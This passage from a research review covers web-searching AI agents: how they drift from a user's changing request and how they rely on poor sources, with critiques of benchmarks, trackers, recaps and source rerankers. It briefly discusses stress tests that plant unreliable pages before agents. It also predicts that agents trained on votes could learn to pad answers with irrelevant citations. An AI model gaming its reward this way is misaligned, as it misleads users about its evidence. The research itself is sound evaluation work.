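| Narrowing | "Recent climate data Durban", then "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 21.8% | 78.4% |
| Broadening | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship", then "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9.0% | 53.0% |

The last column measures how much of each new query the agent could have picked up from pages it had already retrieved. If N is the set of words that are new in a query and E is the set of words in all results returned so far in the session, then

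Adoption rate = |N ∩ E| / |N|

In the Durban example, the new words are "average", "temperature" and "2025". If earlier results contained the first two but not the third, the rate would be 2/3, or 67%. The rate averaged 54% across all steps, or 49% when counting only the results of the preceding query.

The 54% average includes queries with no new words, like the second one about Hitler, which score zero even though there was nothing to trace. Repetitions lower the average for the same reason, and without them it is about 70%. But a common word such as "average" would appear in many web pages anyway, and Ning and colleagues give no rate for unrelated pages as a comparison. They also reconstructed the results by running the queries again, and they cannot tell which pages the agent read. Earlier results may have shaped later searches, which would allow a poor source to influence what the agent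 looks for next, but the overlap does not establish this.

The log contains no final answers, user ratings or other signs of success. In sessions that sought simple facts, the share of steps that were repetitions rose to 43% by the ninth step. An agent that asks twice who owns Handi-Snacks may be stuck, or it may be checking its first answer against another source. Without knowing whether the answer was right, nobody can tell which, so a rule that stopped agents from repeating themselves could do harm by preventing useful checks.

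"In the wild" may also overstate how much of the traffic came from real use. The requests came from only 558 addresses, an average of about 26,000 each, which suggests that automated experiments produced much of the traffic. Ning and colleagues compared a sample of queries with four well-known benchmarks and found that fewer than 0.4% resembled any benchmark question, but they didn't check other test and training questions. Because the log holds only queries, it can't show whether an agent followed a change in the user's request.

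### What eight users could not see or change

Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *InterDeepResearch*) interviewed eight frequent users of existing research agents before building an interface that lets users steer one. Each participant ran a task of their choice in their preferred system and, if the system displayed its progress, said aloud when they would have wanted to step in.

Participants could see that the agent was searching or reading, but they often couldn't tell what it was searching for or how a step contributed to the answer. One user of OpenAI's Deep Research complained that the display gave very little information about the searches or the pages. Others couldn't judge the overall state of the work.

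All eight participants wanted to redirect the agent while it worked. Most existing systems made them wait for the finished report and then start another long run with a follow-up request. One participant, who sometimes noticed the research going off course, said, "I can only watch helplessly as it continues down that path". Another wanted to tell the agent to search more broadly, or to concentrate on a promising discovery. Wanting to concentrate on a discovery is a change of intent that arises from the research, and a user who can't express it until the end may receive a report on a question they are no longer asking.

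Participants also had trouble checking sources. To verify a conclusion, they had to find the right citation in a long report, open the page and look for the relevant passage. A link alone may therefore be little help to someone who wants to judge the evidence.

Eight people are enough to identify problems but not to estimate how common they are. All eight wanted more control, which is unsurprising because two of them had helped develop research agents and Pan and colleagues had asked everyone to choose a task they would like to take an active part in. People who are happy to leave the agent alone might have answered differently.

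### Votes that favour more citations

Most users probably don't check every link, so the number of links may impress them more than what the pages contain. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations covering 13 models between March and May 2025. In each conversation, two anonymous search-enabled models answered the same person side by side. Users cast 12,652 votes for the answer they preferred. Only 22.4% of the conversations went beyond one turn.

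The researchers related votes to the features of the answers with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into scores:

log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> + βd

Here s is each model's general strength, d is the normalised difference between the answers in a feature such as the number of citations, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with votes. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so if two models were equally strong and d were one unit, the answer with more citations would get about 55% of the votes.

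For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported or contradicted the claim attached to it, and labeled the citation "irrelevant" if the page did neither. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, each corresponding to about 57% of votes. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant relationship with votes.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The data fit that conclusion, but they are correlations from a fairly small sample. Length also complicates the interpretation, because longer answers won more votes (β = 0.334) and have room for more claims and more links of every kind. Some users may have preferred a fuller answer without paying attention to its citations.

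The type of source mattered less. Answers that cited technology sites, community platforms such as Substack, and social media did slightly better (coefficients between 0.057 and 0.073), while those citing Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071). These differences may not reflect how credible users find each source. On a sports news question, for example, one voter preferred an answer citing a news outlet to one citing Wikipedia, possibly because the outlet had more recent information.

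Votes like these could nevertheless teach agents to cite more sources rather than better ones. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their data to train reward models, which score answers during a language model's training. A reward model that learned the pattern in the votes would reward an irrelevant link almost as much as a supporting one, and adding a link is easier than finding good evidence. This effect is a prediction, because the study didn't train an agent on the votes. The researchers also propose combining the votes with direct checks of facts and citations, which would reduce the incentive to add irrelevant links. A more selective agent could still win votes, since reasoning models cited fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning but generally won more often.

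## Tests of methods for keeping track of the current request

When an agent misreads a request, people usually have to correct it, sometimes repeatedly. Researchers have tried several ways to spare them this work: restating the request, keeping a running record of it, rewriting the conversation, asking questions early, training models to wait, and giving users better controls. Some tests of these methods involve agents that search the web or write research reports, but none of them measures the credibility of the sources. The tests are therefore evidence about misread requests, and can't show whether an agent that follows a request better also finds more credible sources.

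An agent can fail because it has the wrong idea of what the user now wants, or because it has the right idea and acts on it badly. In the conversation about sleep supplements, it might believe that the 20-dollar limit still applies. Or it might know that the limit is gone but still recommend something from a list it compiled while the limit was in force. An oracle condition, in which researchers give the model the correct current request, helps to separate the two errors:

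Single turn − conversation = (oracle − conversation) + (single turn − oracle)

Each term is a score. The first bracket estimates the loss from having to work out the request, and the second estimates the loss from acting on it with the old conversation still in the context. The split is approximate because an oracle also puts the request where the model is unlikely to overlook it, which may help even a model that had already understood it.

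### Repeating the request

The simplest remedy is to repeat what the user has said. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on the four tasks whose answers they score as right or wrong. In Snowball, the user repeats all the earlier pieces of the request whenever they reveal a new one. In Recap, the conversation runs as usual, and then a final message repeats all the pieces.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
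|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded with Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Sharded with Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered about half of what GPT-4o had lost between Full and Sharded, and 44% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. Snowball recovered 18% and 31%. (The paper puts Snowball's recovery at 15 to 20%, which fits only GPT-4o.)

These users never take anything back, so the final message in Recap correctly states the current request, which makes Recap an oracle condition. That message contains the same facts as the Concat prompt, yet the models scored 14 to 18 points lower with Recap than with Concat. They could solve the tasks from a single message, so most of the remaining loss must come from the earlier conversation.

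A real service can't use Recap in this form, because the user's last message can't be identified in advance. Part of Recap's lead over Snowball may also come from the scoring, since the extra message gives the model another attempt and any correct attempt counts. Snowball is practical but wordy. In the five-piece problem about Jay's snowballs, the user's messages would contain 15 pieces instead of 5.

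Tack and colleagues tested recaps with users who also revise their requests and switch tasks. Their prompt recap adds a fixed instruction to every message after the first, to "first list all the conditions from our conversation that apply to this question", so the model still has to work out the request itself. Their oracle recap states the current goal and conditions. For example, when a user asks for a count of customers instead of a list, the oracle recap adds that the customers must be women born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov. The program that generates the conversation can write this recap because it knows which conditions belong to the current task and which values are the latest.

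Both recaps helped GPT 5.5 on database questions, but the oracle recap helped more. With two task switches, the oracle recap raised the score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% in a single turn. By the formula above, ten of the 15 lost points came from failures to work out the request and five from failures to act on it. A difference of five points on 100 questions could be chance, but the score stayed below 80% in every combination of changes tested. The prompt recap's gains suggest that the conversation sometimes contains all the information a model needs, but the model doesn't collect it unless told to. Users can try the prompt recap by typing the sentence themselves.

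Plain repetition, as in Snowball, suits users who only add details. If a user has changed their mind, Snowball would repeat both the 20-dollar limit and the message that cancels it, and the model would still have to work out which one applies.

### A running record of the request

StateForge, which Zhang and colleagues built and tested on IntentFlux, their benchmark of replaced and withdrawn conditions, resolves such conflicts before the model answers. After every user message, a separate language model called the tracker updates a record of the conditions in force. The record keeps what the user stated apart from what the agent concluded. When the user withdraws or replaces a condition, the tracker deletes it along with any conclusions that depended on it. An invented record for the supplement conversation might look like this:

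| After message | Stated by the user | Concluded by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sleep supplement; at most 20 dollars a month | The 30-dollar blend costs too much |
| 2 | Sleep supplement; at most 20 dollars a month; parent has kidney disease | The 30-dollar blend costs too much; magnesium may be unsafe |
| 3 | Sleep supplement; parent has kidney disease | Magnesium may be unsafe |

If the record lost the price limit in the third message but kept the rejection of the 30-dollar blend, the agent would keep excluding that blend for a reason that no longer applied.

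StateForge then inserts the record between the earlier conversation and the user's latest message, so the model reads the record just before answering and the service can reuse its stored processing of the earlier text. A second tracker records the format the user wants, and a final check can make the model answer again if it gets the format wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two other agent frameworks, using Qwen3.5-122B and the 125 tasks at medium difficulty:

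| What the model received | Mean score | Tasks with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.367 | 26.4% |
| A rolling summary (Deep Agents) | 0.354 | 25.6% |
| A compacted history (OpenHarness) | 0.392 | 29.6% |
| The conversation and StateForge's record | 0.467 | 36.8% |
| The conversation and the correct final request | 0.549 | – |
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 | – |

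StateForge's gain of 0.100 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.030 to 0.171, so StateForge probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Summarising didn't help, and compaction helped only slightly. A shorter history can still contain both an old value and its replacement, or a conclusion that looks sound only because the condition it depended on was cut. Compacting long conversations to save space therefore probably won't do much to reduce intent drift.

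Even perfect tracking would leave a large loss. Qwen scored 0.411 points lower with the conversation alone than with the single message, and supplying the correct request recovers 0.182 of those points. StateForge recovered a little over half of that 0.182. The other 0.229 points are lost in acting on the request, a larger loss than GPT 5.5 had on database questions. Qwen may be more easily distracted, but these conversations are also longer and contain more abandoned values. Reducing this loss would take methods that control the action itself, as edit plans do for research reports, or that remove the old conversation.

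In tests with live tools for deliveries, shops and travel bookings, Qwen scored 0.697 when the request stayed the same and 0.594 when the user changed it without restating it. Giving Qwen the correct request after such changes raised the score to 0.764 and the share of tasks it fully completed from 19% to 31%. A closing message in which the user restated the request raised the score to 0.720, so restating alone was enough to remove the measured loss. Qwen scored higher with the correct request than in conversations without changes, which suggests that a restatement also works as a checklist at the end of a long task.

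StateForge may not need its elaborate record. In a second round of tests, Zhang and colleagues gave two kinds of recap the same number of model calls and the same amount of text as StateForge. StateForge scored 0.428, a "neutral" recap 0.441 and a "generic" recap 0.403. The confidence intervals for both differences include zero, so the test didn't show that either recap is worse than StateForge, but it didn't show that they are equally good either. StateForge could be 0.06 better than the neutral recap or almost 0.09 worse. Until someone runs a larger test, a developer could reasonably start with a recap, which is easier to build.

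### Smaller trackers and training the habit into the model

Running a 122-billion-parameter tracker after every message takes a lot of computing power, so Zhang and colleagues tried smaller ones. With a 9-billion-parameter tracker, the model scored 0.399, which was not significantly below its 0.428 with the largest. It scored 0.312 with a 4-billion-parameter tracker and only 0.156 with a 2-billion-parameter one, far below the 0.367 it had scored with no tracker in the first round. A poor record is apparently worse than none, perhaps because the model relies on it more than on the conversation.

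Zhang and colleagues improved a small tracker, the 2-billion-parameter model, by training it on its own outputs with guidance from a larger model. Its score rose from 0.266 to 0.445. The starting score is puzzling, because a tracker of the same size scored 0.156 in the other comparison, while the largest tracker scored 0.428 in both. The improvement looks real, but the small tracker's apparent win over the largest may depend on the test procedure.

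They also trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to keep the record in its own reasoning, using examples in which a teacher model wrote out each update. Without an outside tracker, its score on changing requests rose from 0.296 to 0.461, but its score on requests given in a single message fell from 0.745 to 0.718.

That drop is small and could be chance, but it matters because most requests are simple. If both figures are accurate, the training would improve the average only if more than 0.027/(0.027 + 0.165), or about 14%, of requests resembled the benchmark's changing ones. In Baumann and colleagues' coding logs, users changed their goal partway through in 5 to 8% of sessions. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since small revisions are more common than changes of goal, but the calculation shows why developers should also test a trained model on ordinary requests. A separate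 tracker avoids the drop on simple requests if the service switches it on only when a user revises something.

### Rewriting the conversation as one request

The rewriting method of Liu and colleagues goes further than a recap because the model that answers sees only a complete request written by another model, the mediator, and not the conversation itself. This addresses both kinds of error, because the mediator works out the request and the old replies are no longer there to interfere.

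A third model derives the mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with the single-message versions of the same tasks. Putting the raw examples in the mediator's prompt instead worked about as well but used 3.6 times as many tokens, so the rules mainly save money.

On the four right-or-wrong tasks, the mediator raised average scores by 20.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 24.1 for GPT-5.2 and 21.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. The gains were largest for commands to other software, at 40 to 46 points, and smallest in maths, at 7.5 to 13. Some of the gain may come from learning how the test questions are worded, since the examples used the benchmark's own phrasing as the target answer.

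With GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the average score only from 53.6 to 54.7. The memory system Mem0, which stores facts and retrieves them later, raised it to 56.5, and the mediator raised it to 73.9. On database questions, the summary lowered the score from 52.5 to 44.9. Summaries and compaction also gave weak results on IntentFlux.

Recap, which uses simple repetition, had raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 16.1 points on the same four tasks, compared with 20.3 for the mediator, although the two experiments differ in their procedures. Most of the mediator's benefit may therefore come from putting the whole request in one place.

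Hiding the transcript from the answering model also prevents it from detecting the mediator's mistakes, such as dropping the kidney disease or keeping the cancelled price limit. When a user complains about the second reference in a list, the model lacks the earlier answer unless the mediator copies the list into the request. Liu and colleagues tested only users who add details, so the mediator's performance when users withdraw conditions is unknown.

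### Asking before a long search

An agent can ask for details the user left out, which no tracker or mediator can recover. Asking is most worthwhile before a research run that may take half an hour. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to question the user before handing the task to a commercial research agent.

Researchers built 371 practice conversations from 50 detailed research requests. They removed explicit conditions from each request and added preferences implied by the rubric for grading the report, such as a wish for an analysis of market structure. They then arranged questions about these hidden wishes in a graph for each request, so that a follow-up appears only after the question it depends on. Each conversation follows a path through one of these graphs.

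Training first used these conversations and then a simulated user. Each question earned

Reward = 2 × match + form

where match measures how close the question comes in meaning to a wish the agent should uncover at that point. Form is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. A question that scored 0.7 for match and asked one thing would earn 2.4. With the simulated user, repeated or irrelevant questions earned a penalty instead of the match score.

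After up to nine questions, another model summarised the answers as a detailed request. The table gives the overall report scores, out of 100, on 50 requests that were not used in training:

| Research agent | No questions | Its own questions | IntentRL's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | – | 45.3 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | – | 42.1 |

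The questions built into the Qwen and OpenAI products uncovered only 6 to 7% of the hidden wishes, compared with 27% for IntentRL. That lead comes partly from asking more questions, but with only three question turns, IntentRL still uncovered 14%, twice as much as the products. With twelve turns, it uncovered little more than with nine, and the reports got worse.

Luo and colleagues report that more capable research agents benefit more, but OpenAI's agent started with the lowest score and gained the most. The test also favours asking questions, because the simulated user's hidden wishes come partly from the rubric that later grades the report, so a good question can reveal some of the grading criteria. On a second set of expert-written tasks, the quality score rose by only 1.7 to 2.9 points. A test with separate user profiles avoids the rubric problem and still showed gains, with OpenAI's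 agent rising from 5.29 to 6.10 for personalisation. But asking badly can do more harm than not asking. In the same test, Qwen's built-in questions lowered its score from 5.73 to 4.59.

### Agents that could ask but don't

An agent may not ask the user questions even when it is allowed to. For *InteractComp*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 210 questions, each describing an obscure person or thing using only features it shares with a famous one. An agent that guesses is likely to name the famous one. Agents in the test could search or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the distinguishing details.

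GPT-5 did best of 17 models, with 13.7% correct. When the models received the distinguishing details at the start, GPT-5 scored 67.9% and OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 71.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding out what the question meant. The researchers had revised any question that two of three test models could answer without asking for clarification, so the low scores of models that didn't ask are partly a result of the design, but the design doesn't explain why they failed to ask.

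Each of eight models did at least as well when it could ask questions but not search as when it could do both, and GPT-5 got 25.2% right without search. Searching seems to replace asking, and each search also uses one of the ten rounds. Doubling the limit to 20 rounds barely changed how often GPT-5 asked questions, with an average of 1.9. Requiring models to ask at least eight questions before answering raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20% to 40%, but Claude Sonnet 4's improved only modestly.

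Asking more doesn't help if the questions are poor. GPT-4o-mini asked questions in 74% of its rounds, but its accuracy was only 7%. Deng and colleagues attribute 70.5% of GPT-5's failures to asking too little before answering, but 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's to choosing the wrong candidate after it had asked and searched. Forcing Claude Sonnet 4 to ask more would therefore not address most of its failures. Running costs were low, at no more than about 8 cents a question for GPT-5. The user's time is a bigger concern, since eight questions are a lot to answer for a one- or two-word result that is still wrong more often than right.

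These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones still ask too rarely. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese questions that take several searches to answer. Each question contains one to three ambiguities, such as a description that fits several people or a reference that doesn't specify the edition. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro scored highest without a reminder, at 43.1%. When the ambiguities were removed, it scored 71.4% and Gemini scored 81.0%.

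Reminding ten models that requests can be ambiguous raised the average number of questions they asked from 0.55 to 1.05 per task, and their average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. They asked about ten extra questions for each additional correct answer. The average task contained 2.2 ambiguities, so the models still left many unresolved. Claude Opus 4.7 completed more of the intermediate steps with the reminder, but its final accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

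Tao and colleagues also compared what the agents did at each ambiguous step:

| Behaviour | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched a lot, then guessed | 51.9% |

The figure for asking is high partly because the simulated user's reply contains a clue that identifies the right answer. The paper treats the lowest figure as evidence that repeated searching is worse than guessing at once. But the agents chose for themselves what to do, so that figure may also reflect longer searches at harder steps. Either way, further searching is a poor substitute for asking the user, because an agent can find all the editions of a book online but not which one the user has in mind.

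Liu and colleagues object that people usually expect an immediate, provisional answer and don't want repeated questions. This is fair for a quick chat, where the user can correct a wrong guess in seconds. The objection is weaker for a long research run, where one question may prevent half an hour of work on the wrong topic. None of these three tests can settle this, because their simulated users never get annoyed. Drift-Bench++ gave its users limited patience and still found that asking helped a lot in customer service, but very little in shopping.

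Asking clarifying questions reduces errors in working out the request, mainly those caused by missing information. Users in these three tests never take back an answer. If they did, each retracted answer would leave another outdated statement in the agent's context.

### Rewarding a model for waiting

An agent can also withhold its answer without asking a question. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) trained models by rewarding them for the right answer in conversations where the user had supplied enough information, and for declining to answer in conversations where something essential was missing.

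The training raised the small model Qwen3-1.7B's score from 58.8 to 71.9 on conversations in which the user reveals a task in pieces. Its score for abstaining when it should rose from 23.0 to 68.4. Without the staged curriculum, which set the order of training, the same model reached only 63.2 and 57.8. Both scores are needed because a model that never answered would abstain perfectly but complete no tasks.

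Waiting works by preventing the first wrong guess, so the model has no old answer to patch. This should reduce errors in acting on the request as well as in understanding it. *Found in Conversation* reached a similar result by training models to defer their answers, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one training method. But waiting doesn't obviously help when the user withdraws a requirement. When the user cancels the price limit, the agent already has enough information to answer and needs to stop using some of it. Liu and colleagues' objection also applies to waiting, perhaps more strongly, since a user who gets neither an answer nor a question may not know what to add.

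### Letting the user steer

Pan and colleagues leave more of the tracking to the user. Their InterDeepResearch interface shows the agent's searches, pages and notes as they appear, along with a graph of how the steps draw on one another. Users can stop the agent at any point, quote a passage from its earlier work and give a new instruction. They can also select a claim and have the system trace it through the notes to the original page.

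In their demonstration, a recruiter wants the profiles of Chinese founders in a group of start-ups. When she sees the agent searching haphazardly, she stops it and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later the agent reports missing pages for companies that aren't on the list. She stops it again, quotes the list and tells it to work through the names in order. Her first intervention corrects the agent's method and her second corrects how it carries out an instruction, so steering can reduce both kinds of error if the user notices them.

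Fifteen frequent users of research agents tried Pan and colleagues' system and rated its steering 4.40 out of 5 on average. They rated the view of the agent's progress at 4.80 and the tracing of evidence at 4.33, though some complained that tracing was slow. These ratings are opinions about one system, which the users did not compare with another. The researchers did not measure how often the agent followed a new instruction or whether the final reports were more accurate. They ran the agent on two standard search tests, but without anyone steering it.

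The interface doesn't remove outdated instructions either. It replaces old search results and pages with pointers to save space, but it keeps every user message in full, so the agent still has to work out which messages apply. One participant wanted to be able to delete parts of the earlier context, and another wanted to edit them. Either feature would let a user remove the 20-dollar limit and any shortlist based on it, instead of adding a message to say that the limit no longer applies.

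## Tests of methods for filtering and ranking sources

Developers can make an agent less likely to rely on a page like the supplement seller's by moving reliable sources up the search results, removing doubtful pages, training the model, restricting it to an approved collection or telling it which sources to prefer. Tests of these methods provide evidence about reliance on poor sources but little about misread requests, because none of them includes a user who changes the request partway through a conversation.

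### Weighting results by type of source

Retrieval systems often rank documents by how closely their text resembles the query. A shop that fills its page with the words "magnesium", "sleep" and "kidney disease" can therefore outrank a clinical guideline. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply the similarity by a reliability weight:

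score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s<sub>d</sub>)

Here q is the query, d is a document, s<sub>d</sub> is its source type and λ is the weight for that type. They chose the weights by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated pages, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated pages.

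Suppose an agent searches for magnesium as a sleep aid in kidney disease and finds four pages. The similarities are invented:

| Page | Similarity | Weight | Score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's product page (unknown source) | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.315 | 4 |
| Kidney specialist's blog | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 3 |
| Government clinical guideline | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.630 | 1 |
| Peer-reviewed trial in healthy athletes | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 2 |

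The shop's page falls from first place to last, and the guideline moves into first. But the trial in athletes also overtakes the specialist's blog, although it is irrelevant to a kidney patient. The ranking also depends heavily on how the sources are labelled. The scheme has no category for shops, and if the software filed the shop under "organisations' reports", its score would be 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, equal to the guideline's.

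Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on 120 health documents and ten questions. For each question, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. The share of relevant documents among those five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The gain is large but slightly odd. The researchers judged relevance by topic, regardless of source type, so weighting source types should not by itself find more documents on the right topic. The relevant documents in this collection probably came mostly from the favoured types, in which case the gain may not carry over to another collection.

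The reranker was much less effective against misleading pages. The researchers had written ten of them, labelled as AI-generated or user-generated, two types that the reranker's weights put near the bottom. These pages still took 14 of the 50 top-five places after reranking, down from 16. Their number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

The main limit of the test is that the software was given a label stating each document's type. On the open web, it would have to determine whether a page is a guideline or a shop's imitation of one. When the researchers gave misleading pages the labels of better sources, the reranker was less able to suppress them. Milder weights would reduce the damage from a wrong label, but they also improve the ranking less. On four of the questions, weights with a narrower range raised the share of relevant documents from 0.50 to only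 0.55, while the original weights raised it to 0.80.

Source weights can change as a system is used. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also adjusted theirs after each question, using feedback from the test's own answer key, which no real service has. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) uses feedback from users instead. It estimates how much each document contributed to an answer, raises or lowers the reliability score of the document's source according to whether the user calls the answer correct, and factors that score into later rankings. This avoids hand-set weights but relies on users to recognise wrong answers. The paper also notes that models sometimes answer without using the retrieved documents, so a reliable source may contribute nothing to the answer.

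### Asking a model to remove doubtful pages

A language model can judge pages that carry no labels. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) placed one unreliable page among genuine search results and had GPT-4.1-mini screen the results before the agent read them. The filter caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and cut the rate of unsafe answers by roughly half in two agents. That is about the reduction one would expect if the pages it removed did no harm and the pages it missed did as much harm as before.

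Warning the agent about unreliable websites in its prompt was largely ineffective. GPT-4.1-mini could often identify a bad page when that was its only task, but when answering questions it often relied on such pages, even after a reminder. A separate screening step therefore seems worth the extra processing. However, most of the pages the filter caught were rather crude, because the researchers had not tried to disguise them. A seller who imitates a medical site would probably get past the filter more often.

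In *RAGCap-Bench*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models could judge credibility by asking them which pages in a retrieved set were less credible. An exact match requires the model to pick all the less credible pages and no others, while the F1 score gives partial credit. If three of six pages are less credible and a model picks two of those three and no others, it has no exact match but an F1 of 80%.

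Exact matches ranged from 10% to 40% across 14 models, and F1 from about 66% to 84%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got 35% exactly right, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B got 40%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 20 such questions, which would make Qwen's lead a single question. Lin and colleagues also discarded questions on which all their test models agreed, so the remaining ones are harder than everyday cases. Still, the scores suggest that a model-based filter will usually remove some bad pages and leave others.

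Lin and colleagues found that the models' reasoning often gave more weight to a page's content than to its origin, so a page that looked informative passed even if its source was questionable. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that run their own searches. They replaced the search tool with a generator that could make a page look trustworthy or not, regardless of whether its content was true. Several open-weight agents answered confidently from pages that looked untrustworthy, even though the addresses came from a list of misleading and fake news sites.

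### Good pages that a filter throws away

A filter's catch rate doesn't measure how many acceptable pages it removes. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked search results came from content farms (sites that mass-produce shallow pages to attract visitors) or similar sites. At that rate, 43 of every 1,000 results would be poor, and a filter that catches 44.2% of them would remove 19. If it also wrongly removed 5% of the other 957, a modest rate assumed for illustration, it would discard 48 acceptable pages, more than two-thirds of everything it removed.

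If a filter removes the only page on a rare condition, the agent may be left with nothing, whereas removing one of ten similar news reports does little harm. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to test cases where a behaviour should occur as well as cases where it shouldn't. For a filter, that would mean including obscure but sound pages in the test and counting how many it keeps.

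Filters that score sites are likely to exclude small and new ones most often. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks a language model's encyclopedia articles against the web, gives each address a quality score from 0 to 100 and opens pages only from sites that score at least 60. It sets individual scores for 133 domains. Unknown addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org get 70, and other unknown secure sites get 35. A careful new site with a .com address is therefore never opened, whereas a supplement seller could register a .org address and pass. The assistants in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit cited thousands of different sites, so nearly all of them would get default scores under a list of 133.

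In a sample of *LLMpedia*'s articles, 433 covered subjects that Wikipedia lacks, and the system found usable evidence on the web for 311 of them. The project excludes the other 122 from its accuracy figures for these subjects and acknowledges a source-selection bias. Some of those 122 failures may have come from paywalls or very short pages rather than from the quality threshold.

Systems that learn from experience can make the disadvantage permanent. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's test, a type of source that never reached the top five kept its original weight. Similarly, a new site that starts near the bottom cannot build a record of good answers if no agent reads it. A model's own judgement may not help much, because the difficult decisions concern sites of middling credibility, which confused the models in Shah and Ozgur's pilot runs.

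Always favouring institutions also has risks. Schuster and colleagues consider institutional trust generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised individuals may be more credible than the official view on some matters. A fixed preference for official sources could make these individuals harder to hear.

Rousseau and colleagues offer a way to score the choice between using a doubtful page and giving no answer. They first calculate the reliability of the evidence:

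ρ = T × R × F

T, R and F are the shares of documents that look trustworthy, are relevant and are factually correct. An agent scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − ρ for admitting it doesn't know. If half the documents look untrustworthy but all are relevant and true, ρ is 0.5 and admitting ignorance scores 0.5. An agent whose filter discarded everything would score 1 when no evidence was reliable and 0 when all of it was. The score is therefore useful for comparing strict and lenient filters if the test includes both good and bad search results.

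### Training a model to discount repetition

Judging pages one at a time doesn't solve repetition, because five copies of a press release may each look acceptable. Deleting duplicates would work in the controlled experiment by Schuster and colleagues, where a second copy of a table had more influence than a second independent source. They warn that it would be harder with real documents, and that software should not delete duplicates without considering their sources.

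They instead trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, to give the same answer with and without repetition. A frozen copy of the model served as the teacher. It saw each conflict with one table per side, while the copy in training, the student, saw the conflict both as it was and with one table repeated. Training minimised

L = 0.2 × D(T<sub>once</sub> ‖ S<sub>once</sub>) + 0.8 × D(T<sub>once</sub> ‖ S<sub>repeated</sub>)

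T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the two answers, and D measures how far apart T and S are. The first term penalises changes to the student's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises the student when a repeated table changes its answer.

The training examples pitted newspapers against private people. Schuster and colleagues then tested the model on government and social media sources, which it had not seen in training, and added an instruction to consider credibility. These are averages over seven training runs, in points:

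| Conflict | Repetition effect before | Repetition effect after | Preference for government before | Preference for government after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The headline figures, a reduction in repetition bias of up to 79.2% and retention of at least 72.5% of the original preference, both come from the top row. In the bottom row, the repetition effect fell by 78.3%, but the preference for government sources almost tripled, possibly because of the added instruction.

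The gain is large and carried over to new types of source. But the test covered only one small model, which chose between two answers about tables without step-by-step reasoning, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent reading real web pages. Training also copies the teacher's ordinary preferences, good or bad. A model that favored the supplement seller before training would still favor it afterwards, but a second copy of the same page would no longer affect its choice.

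### A curated collection against the open web

To compare curated articles with open web search, Einarsson and colleagues put the same 287 questions about the European Union to the Icelandic service in both its modes, and five reviewers with a background in the subject assessed most of the answers:

| Measure | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that judged the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
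| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |

The comparison in the second row favors curated articles. Reviewers could flag a curated article only as outdated, because editors had already approved it, but they could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They chose "untrustworthy" for 87 of the 110 web flags. Most flags reflect one reviewer's opinion, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers.

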